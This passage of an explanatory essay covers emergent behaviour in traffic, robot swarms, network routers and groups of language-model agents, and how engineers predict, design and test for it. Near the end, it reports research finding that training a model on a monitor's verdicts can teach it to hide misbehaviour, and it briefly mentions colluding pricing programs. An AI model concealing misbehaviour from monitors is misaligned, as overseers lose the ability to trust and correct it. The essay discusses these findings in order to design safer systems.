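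A traffic jam is a standard example of weak emergence, yet this calculation finds when one starts without simulating the cars. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) applies the same method to a newer model. Komatsu and Sasa go further and derive the shape of the jam when a is just below its critical value. In simulations, the spacings inside and outside a jam always settled at the same two values, wherever the cars started. Near the critical value, the difference between these spacings is proportional to the square root of how far a is below it, so quadrupling that distance doubles the difference.

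The calculation does not show where on the circuit a jam will form, because that depends on small initial disturbances. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) notes that these disturbances can be so small that the jam seems to have no origin, hence the name "phantom traffic jam". By Bedau's definition, the onset of jams in this model is not weakly emergent, though the exact position of a jam may be. The definition is safer to apply to specific properties of a jam than to the jam as a whole.

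Experiments with real cars support the general picture. One on a 230-metre outdoor circuit showed that jams form at high density without a bottleneck. In a later experiment by the same group, on a larger circuit in Nagoya, Tadaki and colleagues put the critical density at between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, or one car every 11 to 12.5 metres. On a Japanese expressway the figure was about one car every 40 metres. They consider these values consistent because free-flowing traffic on the expressway was three times as fast and drivers needed about three times the distance.

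The formula could not have predicted those densities without measurements of how drivers respond to distance. The calculation also covers only very small disturbances, so it does not determine whether traffic will flow smoothly or jam at densities where the Nagoya drivers produced both. Most importantly, drivers can change their behaviour. A forecast based on the first day in Nagoya, when drivers were unusually cautious, would have predicted smooth traffic on the second day, when jams formed.

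### Predicting a swarm from averages

Roboticists can make similar predictions about swarms using rate equations, which track how many robots are doing each task instead of following every robot. Suppose N warehouse robots search for M heavy crates, and lifting a crate takes two robots. A robot that finds an unattended crate waits beside it for a partner. When a second robot arrives, they lift the crate, a new crate replaces it, and both robots resume searching. A robot that waits too long gives up and resumes searching.

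Let w be the number of robots waiting and s = N − w the number searching. If a searching robot comes across any given crate at rate r, and a waiting robot gives up at rate g, then

dw/dt = rs(M − w) − rsw − gw

The first term counts robots that start waiting, the second those whose partner arrives, and the third those that give up. The fleet lifts rsw crates per minute. For a fixed number of robots, this rate is highest when half are searching and half are waiting, which happens if g = r(M − N). The equation therefore shows, without any simulation, that robots should give up after a while if there are fewer robots than crates, and otherwise should never give up.

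With six robots, ten crates and r = 0.1 per minute, the best value of g is 0.4 per minute, so a robot without a partner should wait 2.5 minutes on average. The equation predicts 0.9 lifts per minute. The true average is 0.74, which one can calculate for a fleet this small from the probability of each possible number of waiting robots. The equation overestimates the rate because the number of waiting robots fluctuates around three, and any departure from an even split reduces the number of lifts. For 60 robots and 100 crates, the error is only about 2%.

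The equation fails if the six robots never give up waiting. It predicts that five will wait, one will search, and the fleet will lift 0.5 crates per minute indefinitely. But the last robot is as likely to find an unattended crate as one where another robot is waiting. If it finds an unattended one, each of the six robots waits at a different crate and the fleet never lifts another. Averages can predict a macro-level quantity well and still miss a different kind of outcome, such as this permanent stop.

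### Agents that learn or read the forecast

The same approach has worked for some populations of language-model agents. Flint and colleagues used a table of single agents' responses to predict which word a large population would settle on. El and colleagues used a model fitted to earlier groups to predict how often groups would reach each kind of outcome. Both predicted macro-level quantities, and neither needed to understand how a language model works internally, just as Bando's model does not require understanding a driver's brain.

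But such a prediction requires knowing how an agent responds in every situation the group might put it in, not just its first answer. That was practical in Flint and colleagues' two-word game, which had 1,024 full histories. With ten letters and the same memory of five interactions, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. If agents exchange ordinary sentences, nobody can test every history, so researchers have to assume that similar histories lead to similar responses.

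Groups that do useful work are even harder to predict. According to Fan and colleagues, developers improve such groups mainly by trial and error. When a change raises a group's score, developers often cannot tell whether the agents are cooperating better or using more computing power. Fan and colleagues also cite evidence that adding agents beyond a certain number can lower performance, because the agents receive too much information. A forecast based on smaller groups could miss this decline.

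Any table of agents' responses goes out of date as the agents learn. If they learn slowly, researchers can measure them again and update the forecast, as they could have done between the two days in Nagoya. If the agents learn as quickly as the group's behaviour changes, researchers also have to predict what the agents will learn.

Agents can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share x of drivers will take a bypass, and some drivers avoid the bypass if they expect it to be busy. Let the share that actually takes it be 1.25 − 1.5x, limited to between 0 and 1. If the service announces the previous day's share as its forecast, and 60% of drivers took the bypass on the first day, then 35%, 72.5% and 16% take it on the next three days. From the fifth day on, the share alternates between 100% and 0%. The past data are accurate, but using them as a forecast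 makes the traffic less stable and every announcement wrong.

A service that knew how drivers respond could announce that 50% will take the bypass, and exactly half would. At least one accurate forecast always exists if the drivers' response changes smoothly with the announcement, but there may be none if it changes abruptly. For example, no forecast is accurate if all the drivers are copies of one program that takes the bypass only when the forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% sends everyone to the bypass, and any other forecast sends no one.

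Boschetti and Gray mention a well-known model of this kind of situation, the Minority Game, in which agents do best by choosing the option that most others do not. Identical agents can avoid the problem by choosing at random. If each of 24 agents tosses a coin to pick a road, the share on the bypass will usually be within about ten percentage points of half, whatever the service announces. The service can then predict the traffic on each road fairly well, but not which road any particular agent will take.

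## Can emergent behaviour be designed?

A designer who wants 24 agents to split roughly evenly between two roads can tell each agent to toss a coin. This is a simple case of the inverse problem, which is to find rules for individual agents that will produce a desired macro-level behaviour. A simulation works out the behaviour from the rules, and it can't simply be run backwards to get the rules from the behaviour.

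Trying every rule is impractical even for simple agents. Suppose a warehouse robot senses only whether each of the four adjacent cells is free, and can move in one of four directions or wait. It can face 16 situations, with five options in each, so there are 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible rules. Testing one per second would take about 4,800 years. If the robot can also tell a wall from another robot, there are 81 situations and about 4 × 10⁵⁶ rules.

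Some goals cannot be achieved unless the rules involve chance, as with the identical drivers who all hear the same forecast. But many different rules often produce much the same macro-level behaviour, so a designer does not have to find one particular rule.

### Three hundred robots and two corridors

Designers can narrow the search by copying a mechanism that works in nature, or by listing the ways agents can obstruct one another and writing a rule for each. *Cooperative Self-Organization to Design Robust and Adaptive Collectives* (Picard and Gleizes, 2005) combines the two methods in a simulation of 300 robots that carry boxes from one room to another. Two corridors, each 30 cells long and one cell wide, connect the rooms. The robots cannot communicate, and they sense objects up to five cells away. If each robot simply heads for its goal, two robots that meet in a corridor block it.

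Picard and Gleizes used ADELFE, a method for designing cooperative agents. The designer gives each agent the skills for its own task, then adds instructions for "non-cooperative situations", such as receiving an ambiguous signal or taking an action that conflicts with another agent's. None of the agents' rules describe the group's overall behaviour. *ADELFE 2.0* compares non-cooperative situations to exceptions in ordinary programming, which are unusual events that a programmer writes special instructions to handle.

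In the corridor simulation, a blocked robot steps aside if it can. If it can't, and the robot facing it has the opposite goal, the one further from its goal backs out. Robots queuing behind it detect it approaching and back out too. This prevents deadlock, but the robots waste time reversing.

Another rule is modelled on ant pheromones. When a robot meets another with the opposite goal, it stores a marker for that place in its memory and tries to avoid the place later. A marker starts at strength 400 and loses 1 at every step unless the robot renews it, much as pheromone evaporates. Unlike pheromone on a trail, the markers repel, and each robot can access only its own. With markers, the fleet carried at least 30% more boxes. The robots also came to use one corridor for each direction, although they had no representation of a corridor. Positive feedback can explain this. Once slightly more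 robots come out of one corridor, those trying to enter it meet more oncoming robots and switch to the other, which makes the flow even more one-sided.

Picard and Gleizes also programmed a simpler design, a fixed circuit out through one corridor and back through the other. Robots following it moved more boxes than robots using the cooperative rules. A designer who knows the layout and can impose a route doesn't need emergence. The cooperative rules are more useful when the layout changes, because a fixed circuit would fail as soon as one of its corridors closed. In a test with four corridors, two randomly chosen corridors closed every 10,000 steps. The fleet took about 2,000 steps to adapt and never deadlocked, though some robots got trapped in closed corridors.

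The one-way traffic also depended on the layout. When the corridors were only nine cells apart, the markers for different corridors overlapped and the pattern never formed. The robots still avoided deadlock, which their rules address directly. Picard and Gleizes had therefore found a fairly reliable solution to the inverse problem for avoiding deadlock, but not for producing one corridor in each direction.

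### How much surprise can an engineer accept?

A designer can also have a computer search for rules that produce the desired behaviour. In evolutionary design, a program generates many sets of rules, scores each by the behaviour it produces, and makes slightly altered copies of the best ones over many generations. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Either way, the designer specifies what counts as success without having to know how to achieve it.

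The disadvantage is that the designer may not understand the result. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, illustrate this with two imaginary jobs for the same engineer. The first is to automate mail delivery in an office building with a cart that follows lines painted on the floor. The client wants the cart to visit certain areas, not get stuck, and leave people room to pass. The engineer turns these wishes into a track layout and can check it with ordinary geometry, so the finished cart should not surprise anyone.

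The company's president then asks for a robot that clears rubbish from the office floors at night. The engineer evolves one, and tests show that it picks up 72% of the rubbish. The president is delighted, but the engineer cannot fully explain the robot's strange routes in terms of its sensors and motors. If the president wants it to work in a different building, the engineer can only evolve it again.

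Ronald and Sipper developed a surprise test with Capcarrère, and by that test the evolved robot's behaviour is emergent and the cart's is not. They call the engineer's lasting puzzlement "unsurprising surprise" because it stays within known limits. Nobody can say why the robot takes a particular route, but everyone expects most of the rubbish to be gone by morning. A "surprising surprise" goes beyond those limits. Their earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, gives the hypothetical example of a face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different.

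Engineers trust a conventional design because a well-understood theory shows where it will work. An evolved design has no such theory, so Ronald and Sipper demand "an extremely rigorous testing regime". They suggest that companies apply the surprise test before launching a product, and that any emergent technology in it should trigger a strict review of its testing.

That is sensible, but tests set limits only for the conditions they cover. If the robot's 72% came from a test with 100 pieces of rubbish, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 63% to 81%. Testing it on 10,000 pieces would narrow this range to about one percentage point either way. But tests done only on bare floors would not show how the robot performs on carpet.

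Surprise matters less when people can check the result directly. In Ronald and Sipper's example, an evolutionary program may take an unpredictable amount of time to find a way to pack goods on a pallet, but anyone can see whether the goods fit. Similarly, a designer could evolve a timetable for a fleet of robots and check it for clashes before using it. Evolved rules for the robots are much harder to check because the robots may meet situations that nobody has tested.

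### Routers that fall into step

Repeated simulation is more useful if the designer also works out which macro-level or micro-level quantities control the result. Floyd and Jacobson (1994) did this in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* for a behaviour they wanted to prevent. Routers, the machines that direct traffic on a computer network, regularly send one another updates. In 1988, each router on a network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory sent one every two minutes. Within hours of restarting after a failure, all the routers were sending their updates at the same moment, although network designers usually assumed that such updates would be spread evenly over time.

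In Floyd and Jacobson's model, a router resets its timer only after it has prepared its own update and processed any that arrive in the meantime. If two routers' timers run out at nearly the same time, each handles both updates, so they finish and reset their timers together, forming a cluster.

Clusters then tend to grow. In the simulations, 20 routers had timers of about 121 seconds, and each update took 0.11 seconds to process. A cluster of ten routers therefore spends 1.1 seconds processing updates in each round before resetting its timers, while a lone router spends only 0.11 seconds. The lone router gains about a second on the cluster each round, so it catches up and joins it within about four hours.

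Random variations in timing can break clusters up again. To find out which effect is stronger, Floyd and Jacobson used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. They found a sharp threshold at which adding a single router can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. They also calculated how much randomness the routers' timers need to prevent this. On one company's network, where a router took about 0.3 seconds to process an update, the timers needed at least a second of randomness. As with the drivers tossing coins, randomness keeps similar agents from all doing the same thing.

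In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul (2006) called for research into "emergent misbehavior", meaning unwanted behaviour of a whole system that is not easy to predict from its components. He wanted better tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce it. According to Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, most of Mogul's examples, including router synchronisation, concern poor performance or unfairness rather than outright failure.

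Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from Brown University, argues that emergent behaviour in a program is hard to distinguish from a bug. An ant does not know what its colony is doing, but a program's author usually has a global view of it, so failing to predict its behaviour looks much like writing a buggy program. This objection is fair for a system with one author, but less convincing for a network, where each router can do exactly what its programmer intended. Floyd and Jacobson also warn that changing a fixed timing rule to stop one case of synchronisation is likely to cause another.

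### When every part meets its specification

Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified its parts. They may have overlooked a requirement, perhaps because it makes sense only for the whole system. Or they may have overlooked an interaction. For example, even if they have verified that components A and B together do one job, and that A and C together do another, C may still interfere with how A and B work together. According to Rushby, this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

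Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a definition of emergence on failures like these. A specification is a statement of what a system, or one agent in it, is required to do. Let F* be the specification for the whole system and F₁ to F_N the specifications for its N agents. Emergence occurs when

F₁ and F₂ and … and F_N are all met, but F* is not

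This can happen because a designer usually has to split the global specification into local ones, and part of it is lost in the split. Altmann and colleagues also give a broader definition, under which a system is emergent whenever the evaluation of the whole differs from the combined evaluation of its parts. That would include desirable cases, such as two robots lifting a crate that neither could lift alone.

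They illustrated the definition with two small simulated worlds, far simpler than today's groups of language-model agents. In each, two agents move on a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan a route that loses few points, and others learn one through reinforcement learning. Each agent plans or learns without taking the other into account, as might happen if a factory bought robots from different companies.

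In the first world, the agents have to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. One agent starts equally far from two coins. If it chooses the coin nearer to the other agent, the other agent gets there first. This repeats at every later coin, so the first agent trails behind and collects nothing. Altmann and colleagues tested 20 layouts with 2 to 12 randomly placed coins, and both planners and learners showed this chasing behaviour in 15 of them.

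In the second world, the agents start in different rooms, equally far from the single doorway between them, and each has a target in the other room. They reach the doorway at the same time and block each other until the simulation stops after 30 steps. Either agent would have reached its target if it had been alone.

Altmann and colleagues repaired these failures without showing the agents the whole system. To stop the chasing, they lowered the planners' penalty for upward steps and made the learners treat a coin as further away if another agent was in the way. This saved at least four steps on average. For the doorway, they gave one learner an extra target that sent it on a short detour, and changed the planners' penalties so that their routes had different lengths. The learners then needed an average of 13 steps and the planners 16.8. But training for the doorway succeeded from only 6 of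 10 random starting points.

The repairs show that small changes to local specifications can fix a global failure, but Altmann and colleagues already knew what the failure was. They also describe the kind of emergence they study as unpredictable, which does not fit the doorway deadlock. Anyone who knows that two agents are equally far from a narrow doorway can predict that they will meet there. The deadlock is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, and it would hardly pass the surprise test. Altmann and colleagues' definition covers any failure that appears when working parts are combined, however obvious it is.

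Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe a similar case in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. One program in a seat reservation system locks the payment records and then the seat records, while another locks them in the opposite order. If each takes its first lock before the other has finished, both wait forever. Computer scientists have fully understood such deadlocks since about 1970, but Kopetz and colleagues count them as emergent because neither program can get stuck like this on its own.

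This breadth is an advantage for safety work. A collision does the same damage whether or not an expert could have foreseen it, and engineers can easily miss a foreseeable failure if they test every agent separately. The definition also gives them a test that does not depend on how surprised they are. Its main weakness is that F* has to be complete. If nobody thought to require that the robots keep a fire exit clear, a fleet that blocks the exit does not violate the specification.

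How to fix a failure depends on why the agents fail, which the definition does not show. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The doorway deadlock is miscoordination, since the agents' goals are compatible. A rule about who goes first solves it because both agents benefit. Pricing programs that collude also benefit from their arrangement, so their designer would have to make coordination harder.

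### Testing groups of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents starts from the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that pass individual safety tests can still fail as a group, and that these failures often take time to develop. It recommends assembling the agents exactly as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment.

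Such tests are hard to make realistic. Some of the biases that Flint and colleagues found became decisive only in large populations, so a test with 20 agents could miss what a larger group will do. Tests can also miss rare failures. A group that passes 300 independent tests in a row could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, or ten failures a day in a system that handles 1,000 jobs a day.

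*AI Assurance* (2026) notes that most organisations discover emergent failures mainly after deployment, and recommends turning those incidents into tests. One danger is a cascade, in which a change to one agent's instructions makes the agents that depend on it perform worse without producing an error message. To test whether they would notice such a failure, engineers can give an agent a complete brief, then the same brief with one item missing, and compare the results.

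*POIROT* (2026) cites research showing that a large share of failures in multi-agent systems comes from system design and misalignment between agents, not from the underlying model alone. Replacing the model with a better one may therefore not fix the problem.

Engineers can also monitor a group of agents while it works. *AgentForesight* (2026) uses a fairly small model to audit stronger agents and predict failures early. It never uses these verdicts to train the agents, because earlier research found that rewarding a model based on a monitor's judgement can teach it to hide misbehaviour. Designers who use reinforcement learning therefore have to keep some checks separate from the reward.

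### Putting the definitions to work

Suppose a company wants to expand a warehouse fleet from 20 robots to 200 without causing gridlock. A designer who shares Bedau's view of emergence would assume that no formula can replace simulation, and so would simulate all 200 robots from many starting positions. Saving the random draws would let the designer replay any gridlock and trace how it began.

A physicist would vary the number of robots per aisle to look for a transition, a density at which traffic stops flowing, and check how that density changes with the robots' speed and reaction time. This matters because, as with the routers, one extra robot might cause gridlock. If so, years of smooth operation with 20 robots are little evidence about 21, let alone 200. The analysis can also show which quantity to change, as it did with the randomness in the routers' timers.

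Measuring synergy would help if the robots had to combine different pieces of information, but synergy would be a poor design target for this fleet. Once Picard and Gleizes's robots had settled into one-way traffic, the direction of any one robot in a corridor showed the direction of all the others there. This redundancy would probably make Ψ negative, so a designer who adjusted the rules to raise Ψ might destroy the pattern that helped the robots carry more boxes.

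Fan and colleagues propose using their collaboration gain, Γ, to judge design changes in groups of agents that solve problems together. The designer changes one factor, such as who reports to whom, while keeping the computing budget fixed. If performance improves, the designer attributes the improvement to better collaboration only if Γ is reliably above 1. This test prevents designers from keeping a complicated group that a single agent could outperform, but it can misjudge individual changes. Suppose a single agent scores 50%. A change that raises a group's score from 40% to 45% fails the test because Γ is still only 0.9 (45/50), while a change that raises another group's score from 55% to 60% passes. Both changes add five percentage points, so the designer should also compare Γ before and after each change.

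To check the joint specification, a designer writes down what the whole fleet must do and tests the robots together. Testing them in pairs is not enough, because a third robot can disrupt two that work well together. Ten types of robot form 45 pairs of different types but 1,013 combinations of two or more types, so the designer will usually have to concentrate on the combinations the company will use.

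Some requirements are also hard to divide among the parts. For example, a car's brakes can't meet the requirement "avoid collisions" on their own, because they only slow the wheels. As Rushby explains, Black and Koopman (2009) suggest giving each component its own goal and treating whatever part of the system's safety goal these don't cover as an unknown, X, which the designer tries to minimise. In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, they applied their method to a partly self-driving car and monitored the system's and components' goals while it ran. If the car violates its safety goal while every component meets its own, the designer has found part of X.
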